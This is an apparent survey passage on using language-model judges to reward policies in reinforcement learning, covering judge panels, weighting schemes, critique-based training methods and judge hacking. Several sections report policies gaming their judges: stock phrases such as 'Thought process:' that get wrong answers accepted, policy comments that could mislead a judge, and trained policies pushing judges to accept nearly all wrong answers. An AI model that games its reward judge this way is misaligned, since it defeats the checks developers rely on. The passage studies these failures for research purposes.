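Replacing one large judge with several small ones became popular after Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues tested the idea on six data sets in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Their panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge, showed less bias towards its own members' families, and cost less than a seventh as much. Kohli's results don't contradict this, because Kohli compared a panel with whichever of its members turned out to be best, while Verga and colleagues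 compared theirs with a large judge of the kind most evaluations used.

Removing one judge's quirks helps training, but how much depends on how the program combines the verdicts. Suppose four answers are equally good. Two judges accept all of them, and a third rejects the two that lack bullet points.

| Method | Rewards | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Third judge alone | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
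| Average of the three | 1, 1, 0.67, 0.67 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Majority of the three | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Averaging shrinks the quirk to a third of its size, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores it to full size. The majority vote eliminates the quirk, but if the third judge had rejected those two answers for a factual error that the others missed, the vote would have discarded the only useful verdict. Averaging does reduce the quirk's influence in groups where the answers differ clearly in quality, because most of the spread in scores comes from the other judges' verdicts.

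### Learning the weights

Weights help most when the judges measure different things or use the scale differently. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten judges, each with a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. They trained small models to predict an overall rating from the ten scores. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in ratings that the prediction explains.

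| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Smooth curve fitted to each judge's score | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

The single judge's low score is unsurprising because no one quality determines an overall rating. The learned methods also still performed well when the researchers distorted the judges' scales, for example by making them score too harshly or avoid extreme scores, while the mean's R² fell by up to 40%.

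The ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, so the study shows that learned weights can imitate another model. It has no human ratings for comparison. The weights also reflect gaps in their training data. The harmlessness judge contributed almost nothing to the predictions, perhaps because few of the answers were harmful. A policy trained on such a combination would lose little reward by becoming harmful.

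#### Separating quality from shared bias

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tackle the shared error directly, without correct labels. One version of their method works like this:

1. A program calculates how closely each pair of judges' scores move together once the other judges' scores are taken into account.
2. It splits this pattern into links between particular judges and hidden factors that affect many judges at once.
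3. It treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as biases.
4. It weights each judge according to how closely its scores follow the quality factor.

On a set of peer reviews, one of the factors the method classed as a bias had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, which is the kind of bias it should find. The third step is the weak point because the method will treat length as quality, and reward it, if the judges agree more about length than about quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of human ratings when this seems likely.

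With 11 to 20 small judges, this version had the lowest error on all six scoring data sets. The largest reduction was 26.8% relative to a majority vote, on a set called UltraFeedback. Majority votes suit numerical scores badly, though, and the reduction there relative to a plain average was 9%. A second version, for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences, beat both the majority vote and the average on all six data sets of that type. On a set of summaries, it was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the average. The first version did worse than the average on three of those six sets.

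Unequal weights can cancel an error that judges share. Suppose one judge's score is quality plus a bonus for length, and another's is quality plus twice that bonus. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so they amount to one effective vote, but doubling the first score and subtracting the second gives quality exactly. Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as other weighting schemes, because no weighting can extract a third independent vote from about 2.2 effective ones. This goes too far, because the effective-votes formula describes an average with equal weights.

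In practice such weights are unreliable. Kohli tried setting them from the error correlations, which closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI. Giving a judge a negative weight is also risky in training, because the policy can raise its reward by writing answers that the judge correctly scores low.

### Requiring every judge to agree

A developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding bad answers can require the judges to be unanimous. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies this rule for database queries, accepting a query only if every judge on a committee approves it. *ZeroGUI* (2025) used voting to train a policy that operates software through its screen. The researchers called one judge several times on the screenshots of each attempt and gave a reward of 1 if a majority of the calls reported success, or all of them under a stricter rule. They hid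 the policy's own comments from the judge because these could mislead it into reporting success for a failed attempt. In their experiments, rewarding failed attempts did more harm than missing successful ones.

Requiring every judge to accept an answer prevents false rewards only if the judges wrongly accept different answers. Suppose each of three judges accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and 20% of the policy's answers are good. The table compares independent errors with a case in which all three judges accept the same fifth of the bad answers and each has a one-in-eight chance of accepting any other bad answer. The lead is the average difference in advantage between good and bad answers in a large group.

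| Rule | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted, independent errors | Lead | Bad answers accepted, shared errors | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 30% | 1.22 | 30% | 1.22 |
| Majority of three | 97% | 22% | 1.57 | 23% | 1.52 |
| All three agree | 73% | 3% | 1.88 | 20% | 1.14 |

Requiring every judge to approve an answer gives the strongest signal when the judges' errors are independent. If the judges share errors, this rule is worse than a single judge, because it still rejects good answers but no longer catches many of the bad ones. It also produces more ties. Even with independent errors, no answer would be rewarded in 23% of groups of eight, compared with 3% under majority voting.

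Kohli's MNLI data lie between the two cases. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, and when they didn't, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Agreement is therefore informative, but the judges were still wrong on 9.1% of the unanimous items, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02%.

Weighting the judges doesn't make a panel safe against deliberate tricks either. Zhao and colleagues tested wrong answers built around stock phrases known to fool judges. When the phrase was "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted 67.4% of the wrong answers and CARE accepted none. With "Solution", however, CARE still accepted 37.1%, compared with 55.8% for the majority vote, so a policy that found this trick would be rewarded for it more than a third of the time.

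### Training a policy on a panel's rewards

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how often a panel gives the right label, which is slightly different from what matters in training. If every judge is 2 points too harsh on all the answers to one prompt, their errors are correlated but harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group mean. Neither Kohli nor Li and colleagues separated these errors from harmful ones when they measured correlations. To estimate a panel's effective number of votes for GRPO, a developer would have to subtract each judge's average error within a group before calculating the correlations.

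*EvoLM* (2026) compared policies trained on rewards from five small judges, combined in five ways, with a policy trained on only one of those judges, Qwen3-1.7B. The single-judge policy scored highest, at 69.3%. The policies trained on all five judges scored between 66.2% and 67.7%, and the best of these was trained with a rule that penalised disagreement among the judges.

The researchers think the added judges made the signal less clear because they used the scale differently. That can only be part of the explanation, because averaging never reverses an order on which all the judges agree. Differences in scale matter when the judges disagree. If one judge scores two answers 6 and 7 and another scores them 9 and 3, the averages are 7.5 and 5, so the judge with the wider range determines which answer ranks higher.

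Rescaling each judge's scores within the group before averaging would give the judges equal influence, but it would also magnify the noise from a judge that gives the answers nearly equal scores. A simpler explanation for the result is that some of the added judges were less accurate, since three of the four had only about a billion parameters. Qwen3-1.7B was also the evaluation judge, which may have favoured the policy trained on it alone.

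## Learning from the critique without reducing it to a score

However many judges a developer combines, the policy still receives one number per answer, and the critiques go unused. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the information this can waste. A problem states that 1,970 positive integers add up to 2,007 and asks for the largest possible sum of their cubes. The policy correctly chose one 38 and 1,969 ones and calculated that 38³ is 54,872, but it got the final addition wrong and answered 59,110 instead of 56,841.

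A right-or-wrong reward gives this answer 0, the same as an answer with no sensible idea in it. If other answers in the group succeed, GRPO makes every sound step in this answer less likely. But in its critique, the judge approved the choice of integers and identified the addition as the only error.

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. A critique can identify one wrong token in a 1,000-token answer, which takes about ten bits, and can also describe how to fix it. The extra information helps only if it is true and the policy can use it.

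### Training on revised answers

Song and colleagues' main method, a form of Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback (RLTF), uses the critique to produce a better answer and then trains the policy to give that answer without the critique.

1. The policy answers the prompt.
2. A judge writes a critique of under 200 words, ending with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect.
3. The policy reads the prompt, its first answer and the critique, and writes a revised answer that doesn't mention either of them.
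4. A checker or a judge gives the revised answer a reward.
5. Training makes the revised answer more or less likely as a response to the original prompt alone.

The last step is needed because users rarely supply a critique. Using GRPO on both answers without this step made the policy better at revising, but on most tests its first answers were little better than after ordinary GRPO.

The revised answer's advantage is its reward minus a baseline. Song and colleagues use the average reward of the first answers as the baseline. If they used the average reward of the revised answers instead, every advantage would be 0 whenever all the revisions were correct, and the policy would learn nothing from those critiques. With eight revisions that each have a 95% chance of being correct, this would happen in 0.95^8 = 66% of groups. The table compares the two baselines when two of the eight first answers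 were correct.

| Revised answers | Baseline from revised answers | Baseline from first answers |
|---|---|---|
| All eight correct | 0 each | +0.75 each |
| Seven correct, one wrong | +0.125 each; −0.875 for the wrong one | +0.75 each; −0.25 for the wrong one |

As the first answers improve, their average reward approaches 1 and the advantage of a correct revision shrinks towards 0, so the updates get smaller. If every first answer and every revision is wrong, there is still no update.

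In principle, the method should also correct for the policy having read a critique before writing the revision. The standard correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the revision's probability without the critique to its probability with it. Small differences at each token multiply over a long answer, and on the 30 competition problems of AIME24 the two probabilities typically differed by a factor of about 10^62. Song and colleagues leave the correction out, which biases the update but made training more stable and more successful.

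### Predicting the critique

Their second method trains the policy to predict the judge's critique from the prompt and the first answer. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which the loss falls as the policy assigns more probability to each token the judge wrote. The researchers add this loss to the usual reinforcement learning on first and revised answers.

Every answer gets a critique, even when none gets a reward. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, it needs about 100 attempts to see one success, but it can learn from all 100 critiques. Song and colleagues argue that learning to criticise should improve the answers because both tasks use the same internal representations, so learning to recognise a mistake also changes how the policy solves the problem. In their simplified mathematical model, critiques can change representations that rare rewards barely affect, though this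 doesn't prove that the answers get better. A policy trained to criticise answers can also criticise and revise its own after training.

### What the critiques added

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B using critiques written by Qwen3-235B. The scores below are for answers the model wrote without a critique. The first five tests have checkable answers, and judges scored the writing from 1 to 10.

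| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO on both answers | Trained on revisions | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tellers and liars | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Distances in a grid | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
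| LitBench stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles, where the training and test problems come from the same generator, and modest on mathematics. Feedback Descent, which uses critiques to improve the prompt and leaves the policy unchanged, scored 8.25 on LitBench after seeing only 20 training examples. Much of the trained policy's improvement on LitBench may therefore come from learning what the judge likes, which a prompt can also convey. On the broader WritingBench tasks, Feedback Descent scored 5.30, below the untrained policy, while the policy trained on revisions kept a gain of 1.0.

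Training on revisions worked less well when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct. But the full critiques often included the solution as well as locating the mistake. In a shortest-path example, the policy had answered that the maze was impossible, and the critique listed every square on the route to the destination. In the sum-of-cubes example, the critique gave the correct total. The judge had about 30 times as many parameters as the policy, so some of the gain probably comes from the solutions a stronger model provided. A critic no stronger than the policy, or one prevented from revealing the answer, would be a better test of whether criticism itself helps.

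### Token-level targets from a model that has read the feedback

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, skip the revised answer. Their method, SDPO, uses one model as both student and teacher, much like the method for training judges on reviewers' explanations. Only the teacher sees the feedback, and it rereads the student's answer without writing a new one. Each possible next token then gets its own advantage:

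advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The student writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose after `n`, the student gives "+ 1" a probability of 90% and a closing bracket 10%, while the teacher gives them 30% and 70%. The advantages are log(0.3 ÷ 0.9) = −1.10 for "+ 1" and log(0.7 ÷ 0.1) = +1.95 for the bracket. Where the student and teacher give a token the same probability, as they would for the function's name, the advantage is 0.

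SDPO can therefore learn from a group in which every answer failed. It also needs no extra sampling, since it only rereads existing answers, which is much faster than writing new ones. The teacher has to change slowly, though, because training eventually broke down when the teacher was the latest version of the student.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using error messages and failed tests as feedback. If another answer in the group had passed the tests, they showed the teacher that answer too. SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. In a further experiment, they trained the model repeatedly on one very difficult problem at a time. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model. GRPO could not have started learning on these problems until it had found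 a solution.

Two other comparisons help to explain the gain. The first averages SDPO's advantages over all the tokens in an answer, which leaves one number per answer, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but beat GRPO. A single number per answer can therefore keep some of the feedback's value, provided it comes from a model that has read the feedback.

The second comparison varied what the teacher saw.

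| Feedback shown to the teacher | Accuracy after 60 steps |
|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 39.9% |
| A correct answer from the group | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |

The text describing the failure was less useful on its own than a correct answer to compare with, and a program can only identify a correct answer by testing it.

SDPO also depends on the model's ability to understand feedback. It only slightly outperformed GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models, and did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hübotter and colleagues did not test it on open-ended writing.

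### Whether the teacher can find the mistake

A signal at every token is useful only if it is strong where the answer goes wrong. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) measured this on wrong answers to logic and mathematics problems, using answers whose faulty sentences other models had marked. They compared the teacher's reaction just after the first error with its reaction after sound sentences in the same answer, and expressed the difference in standard deviations. At the error, a useful teacher should change its predictions more and assign lower probability to the student's wrong tokens. The table shows results for the easier of two sets of mathematics problems.

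| What the teacher has read | Qwen3-1.7B: extra shift at the error | Qwen3-1.7B: support for student's tokens | Olmo-3-32B: extra shift at the error | Olmo-3-32B: support for student's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct solution | +0.14 | −0.14 | +0.21 | −0.09 |
| The model's own critique | +0.25 | −0.14 | +0.54 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.2's critique | +0.99 | −0.90 | +0.96 | −0.50 |

Seeing a correct solution barely helped the teacher find the error, although GPT-5.2 wrote its critiques from the same solution. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that to find a mistake, a model must compare the solution with the answer step by step, which it can do while writing a critique but not while assigning probabilities to tokens it didn't write. GPT-5.2 located an error to within five sentences in 57% to 67% of wrong answers, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in about 20%. GPT-5.2 also helped decide which marked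 errors to count, which may have made its critiques look more accurate than they were.

This seems to conflict with SDPO's results, where providing a correct answer helped more than providing the error messages. The tasks differ, and a correct answer might help by moving the policy towards an approach that works, without identifying where the policy's own attempt failed.

That kind of help may also weaken reasoning. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's and contained fewer words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which Hübotter and colleagues regard as a gain in efficiency. But *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that suppressing expressions of uncertainty too strongly can damage reasoning, even when the policy trains on correct answers. A teacher that has been given the solution has little uncertainty to express.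 In Maniparambil and colleagues' logic puzzles, a teacher given a critique favoured words of self-correction at 23.9% of the tokens after an error and 7.7% of tokens elsewhere. When the teacher was given a correct solution instead, the share was 4.9% in both places.

Training results partly support using specific critiques. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), critiques that followed the answer's own steps led to better accuracy than GRPO or a reference solution. However, Li, Xue and colleagues found in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) that self-distillation improved mathematics and coding only under narrow conditions, and otherwise led to longer answers, gradual decline or collapse. The teacher's token-level signal didn't predict which would happen, so a sharper reaction to errors doesn't guarantee better training.

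### Training the teacher to read feedback

SDPO never trains the teacher to interpret feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones during training. The paper's method, VPD, alternates between two kinds of update.

In the teacher update, a program computes the log ratio of a whole answer's probability with the feedback to its probability without it. The log ratio is +0.69 if the feedback doubles the probability of a correct answer, and −0.69 if it halves the probability of a wrong one. Training raises the ratio for correct answers and lowers it for wrong ones. In the student update, the policy moves towards the teacher's token probabilities, as in SDPO. The researchers make one teacher update for every five student updates, because updating the teacher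 either more often or less often worked worse.

On LiveCodeBench, VPD scored 49.6%, compared with 47.3% for SDPO and 45.6% for GRPO in the same study. The test has 131 problems, so VPD's lead over SDPO is about three problems. The difference is clearer in the average scores on science questions.

| Training method | Feedback | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 69.8% | 73.1% |
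| SDPO | A correct answer from the group | 66.3% | 74.4% |
| VPD | A correct answer from the group | 74.3% | 77.2% |
| SDPO | The model's own critique | 67.5% | 74.9% |
| VPD | The model's own critique | 72.0% | 78.1% |

In the last row, each model criticised its own failed answers, and VPD still beat GRPO by two to five points. This is partial evidence against the objection that critiques work only by passing on a stronger model's knowledge.

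GRPO finished ahead of both VPD and SDPO in two settings, on mathematics and when training started from a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions). SDPO collapsed in both settings, while VPD collapsed later or declined more slowly. Li and colleagues suspect that a base model can't interpret the feedback, and that on mathematics an imprecise critique keeps the policy on a flawed line of reasoning when it should be exploring others. VPD also takes 30% to 55% longer to run than SDPO.

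### Dividing a verdict among the tokens

In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for detail in the judge's internal calculations instead of its text. For each criterion in a rubric, the judge writes only "True" or "False". The program then calculates which tokens in the answer most affected that verdict.

1. It calculates how much the log probability of the verdict would change if each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the judge, changed slightly.
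2. It multiplies this gradient by the embedding, which gives each token a score for its contribution to the verdict.
3. It converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
4. It divides the criterion's reward among the tokens according to those shares.

Each token's credit is then its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens, on the principle that early choices make later ones possible. Suppose an answer of four tokens meets a criterion worth 1, and the tokens' shares are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Their credits are 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1.

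The method's version of GRPO compares these credits with the average over every token in the group. If every answer in the group has the same four credits, ordinary GRPO would make no update. In this version, the mean is 0.575 and the advantages are +1.11, +0.85, −0.72 and −1.24, so the end of even a perfect answer becomes less likely because little reward remains by that point.

Grad2Reward is also less informative about failures. When an answer fails to meet a criterion, every token gets a reward of 0, so the rewards don't show where the answer went wrong. The exception is a criterion that describes a fault and carries a negative weight. If the judge finds that fault, the penalty goes to the tokens that led to the finding.

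Grad2Reward nonetheless outperformed GRPO on HealthBench. With a frozen copy of the untrained policy as the judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 44.5, compared with 39.5 for GRPO, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.1, compared with 47.8. Two different models graded the final answers, and Grad2Reward scored higher with both. Using a much larger judge, Qwen3-30B, raised the smaller policy's score only from 44.5 to 45.9.

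How the shares are chosen matters, because spreading a reward over tokens is evidently not enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues also tried basing the shares on the size of the gradient alone. Their comparison mislabels the untrained model's scores as GRPO's, which makes these simpler versions look better than GRPO on every test. They did worse than GRPO's actual scores from the main experiment on two of the four tests.

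### Training critics by the revisions they produce

A critique can be accurate and still not help the policy that has to act on it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that a judge rated critiques from larger models more highly, but the same policy's revisions were hardly any better with these critiques than with those from smaller models. Giving the same critiques to a larger policy improved the revisions considerably.

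They therefore trained a critic, a model that only writes critiques, based on the revisions the policy made in response. The critic writes four critiques of the same answer, and the policy revises the answer once for each. A judge reads the prompt, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It checks whether the critic found a real weakness, whether the policy followed the advice, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether the revision still followed the prompt. It gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which becomes the critic's reward in GRPO.

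A second judging step, which isn't given the critique, compares each revision with the first answer. Revisions that win become the preferred answers in the DPO pairs used to train the policy. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter critic and a Qwen3-8B policy and got these results on WritingBench, scored here out of 100.

| Critic used to produce the pairs | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.33 |
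| Untrained critic, 120 billion parameters | 75.41 |
| Trained on how good the critique looks | 75.18 |
| Trained on how good the revision is | 75.63 |
| Trained on advice that is valid, followed and effective | 75.96 |
| The same, with critic and policy trained in turn | 76.72 |

About 70% of the total gain came from using any capable critic. The differences between critics are small, and the reported margins of error come from sampling each trained policy three times, so they don't show how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated. A blind test with people gives more evidence that training the policy and critic in turn helps. On 50 writing prompts, a majority of three raters preferred the policy trained this way on 36 and the policy trained with a fixed critic on 5.

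A separate experiment tested whether the content of the critique mattered. Asking the policy to revise its answer without a critique raised the average score by 0.97. A generic critique raised it by 1.01, a trained critic's critique of a different answer by 0.55, and the critique written for the answer being revised by 2.78. About a third of the apparent benefit of a critique therefore comes from having a second try.

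### Where a score still enters

These methods are often presented as alternatives to learning from scores, but each of them uses a score or a right-or-wrong label somewhere.

| Method | Where a score or label enters | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on revisions | Sets the weight and direction of each update | Puzzles, mathematics | Stories and other writing |
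| Predicting critiques | Added to ordinary reward-based training | Puzzles, mathematics | Stories and other writing |
| SDPO | Selects correct answers to show the teacher | Code, science, tool use | None |
| VPD | Trains the teacher to separate right from wrong | Code, science, mathematics | None |
| Grad2Reward | The verdict is the reward being divided | Mathematics | Medical and scientific questions |
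| Critics trained on revisions | Rewards the critic and selects the policy's pairs | None | Writing, research reports |

SDPO comes closest to doing without a score, since it can learn from an error message alone. Even then, the teacher converts the text into numbers, one for each possible token instead of one for the whole answer. Those numbers depend on the model's own understanding of the feedback.

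The scores also guard against reinforcing bad revisions. In one of Song and colleagues' puzzles, Lucas says that Avery and Emily are not both truth-tellers. The policy first answered that all three were truth-tellers, which is impossible, but it gave the correct solution after reading a critique. If the revision had repeated the mistake, a program could have detected this and given the revision a reward of 0. Without that check, training would have made the wrong answer more likely on the first attempt.

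A false critique does the most direct harm when the update uses the critique itself instead of a score. In the Python example, "all numbers from 1 to n" would normally include n. If the user did want n, the feedback was wrong and the original code was right, but SDPO would still make the same change to the token probabilities. Training a policy to predict critiques has a similar weakness, since the loss rewards it for reproducing the judge's mistakes. VPD has some protection, because its teacher can learn to ignore feedback that makes correct answers less likely.

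False critiques are probably common in open-ended work, where even correct verdicts often come with flawed reasons. A reward can filter out the resulting revisions only if it isn't based on the same mistake. Suppose a judge reads "count limit 100" as a limit on characters when the user meant words. It criticizes a good advertisement as too long, and the policy shortens it. If the same judge scores the revision, it will reward the shorter version, and the policy will learn to write that version even without the critique.

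## What happens when a model is trained against a judge

Developers usually choose a judge by testing its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. During training, the policy learns to produce whatever answers the judge rewards, including those it rewards by mistake, so the judge may soon be assessing answers quite unlike those in the test.

### Whether accurate judges train better policies

Most of the evidence comes from scalar reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its score strongly predicted how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers. In reinforcement learning, an important factor was whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model lineage, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to improve the policy less. Accuracy on the prompts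 used in training predicted the policy's improvement much better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the ranking of the policies after PPO training. The rank correlation was 0.37 for its own benchmark, and 0.14 and 0.03 for two others.

Picking the best of several answers puts much less pressure on a judge than training does. Taking the best of 40 shifts the distribution of answers by at most ln 40 − 39/40 = 2.7 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. In two of the set-ups tested in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), the model being trained had moved between 5 and 16 nats by the time it was clearly exploiting its judge.

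Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The judge saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table shows six judges of the smaller policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training. AUC again measures how well the judge's scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
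|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

A false-positive rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the rate during it. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers. At that threshold, Qwen2.5-3B accepted about 27% of wrong answers at first, but at least 86% later in training. The wrong answers that judges accepted were often fluent. In one that Qwen2.5-7B accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

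More accurate judges were generally harder to fool. Across 12 pairs of policy and judge, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and how much the policy eventually fooled it was −0.69. But three judges in the table with almost the same AUC ended up accepting between 76% and 89% of wrong answers, so accuracy leaves much of the variation unexplained.

Wang also ran a control that rewarded correct final answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points in the control, but under the five judges tested with that policy, it was no higher at step 150 than at the start. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points in the control, which could be chance, so its lack of progress under the best judge may be due to the short training run. But the control produced nothing like the smaller policy's falls to 9% and 2% under other judges.

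Accuracy can also mislead because it counts only whether the judge puts two answers in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one. What slows it down is low reward variance, meaning that the model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows in proportion to

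(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Suppose half the policy's answers are good. If a model scores good answers 0.9 and bad ones 0.1, its scores have a variance of 0.16. A model that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 is just as accurate, but the variance is 6,400 times smaller, which makes the minimum time about 19 times longer. GRPO's division by the standard deviation should offset a uniformly narrow scale like this one, but not ties or noise.

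The variance also depends on the policy. A judge may give a weak policy's answers clearly different scores but give all of a stronger policy's answers the same score. Razin and colleagues conclude that a benchmark can't identify the best reward model without considering the policy being trained.

### Three choices in how to ask the judge

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues studied this question with judges that write out their judgements. They varied how the judge gave its verdicts, measured the quality of those verdicts, and trained policies on the resulting rewards.

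The researchers trained two policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, each against two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. The training data were about 17,000 medical and 16,000 science questions, each with its own rubric. GRPO sampled eight answers per question, and each answer's reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria it met. The researchers tested the medical policies on HealthBench and 500 held-out questions, and the science policies on ResearchQA and another 500 held-out questions. Two policies, two judges and four tests make 16 comparisons for each choice.

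In the reference set-up, the judge assessed one criterion per call, wrote a critique, and then answered true or false. The researchers changed one feature at a time:

- The judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10.
- The judge gave its verdict before the critique, or gave no critique.
- The judge assessed all the criteria in one call.

The table shows the average change in the policies' test scores, calculated from the published means on a 100-point scale.

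| Change from the reference set-up | Comparisons in which it scored higher | Average change with the weaker judge | Average change with the stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 10 of 16 | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Verdict before critique | 12 of 16, with 2 ties | +1.8 | about 0 |
| All criteria in one call | 6 of 16 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

#### Ratings

Training on ratings worked better than training on true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge and three of eight with the weaker one. Yet the stronger judge was less accurate when it gave ratings than when it answered true or false in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy (two policies in two domains). This is the study's clearest example of less accurate verdicts leading to better training.

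However, the accuracy figures for the two formats aren't strictly comparable. A true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating of 7 counts as 90% right if the reference is 8. Ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight settings, but that measure gives the same kind of partial credit. A one-point change in a rating lowers the score a tenth as much as a flipped verdict does.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings help because they separate more answers, and ratings did lower the tie rate (the share of answer pairs with equal rewards) in all eight settings. But one of their own results doesn't fit this explanation. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing a critique, 69% of pairs tied and 39% of groups gave no signal, compared with 35% and 6% when it wrote a critique first. The two policies scored almost the same, at 26.2 and 26.1 on HealthBench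 and 32.3 and 32.1 on the held-out questions. The tie rates come from a single run, but the result suggests that a policy can learn well from a signal with many ties, as long as the remaining differences are real.

#### Critique order

Putting the verdict first scored best or tied for best among the three critique options in 12 of 16 settings, including two ties. Only the weaker judge benefited, with this order best or tied for best in all eight of its settings. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then reach a verdict that agrees with it, which can't happen when the verdict comes first.

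That can't be the whole explanation, because a judge that writes no critique is protected just as well. Yet in 12 of 16 settings, policies trained with no critique scored lower than those trained with a critique after the verdict. A critique written after the verdict can't have affected it, so the difference must come from chance or from the changed instructions, since telling a judge that it will have to justify its verdict may change the verdict.

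The verdict-first order also did well on the researchers' quality measures. It was the most accurate of the three in five of eight settings, and in seven of eight its critiques supported its verdicts more often than critiques written first did. The second result is little evidence of how well the judge reasons, since a critique written to defend a known verdict will naturally agree with it.

#### Batching

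Assessing all the criteria in one call made the judge less accurate in seven of eight settings. In all eight, it also produced more groups in which every answer had the same reward. The share of such groups rose most, from 3% to 34%, when the weaker judge assessed Qwen3-1.7B's science answers. The policy's score on the held-out science questions fell from 51.6 to 49.4.

But batching saves computation. With eight answers and a rubric of seven or eight criteria, it replaces about 60 calls with eight. A developer could use the saved computation to run a stronger judge. In Zhang and colleagues' results, training with the stronger judge and batching produced a better policy than training with the weaker judge and no batching in six of eight comparisons, by an average of 0.7 points.

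#### How much weight the differences can bear

Most of these effects are small. A fair coin would come up heads at least 10 times in 16 about 23% of the time, and many of the gaps are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The most consistent finding is that putting the verdict first helps a weak judge.

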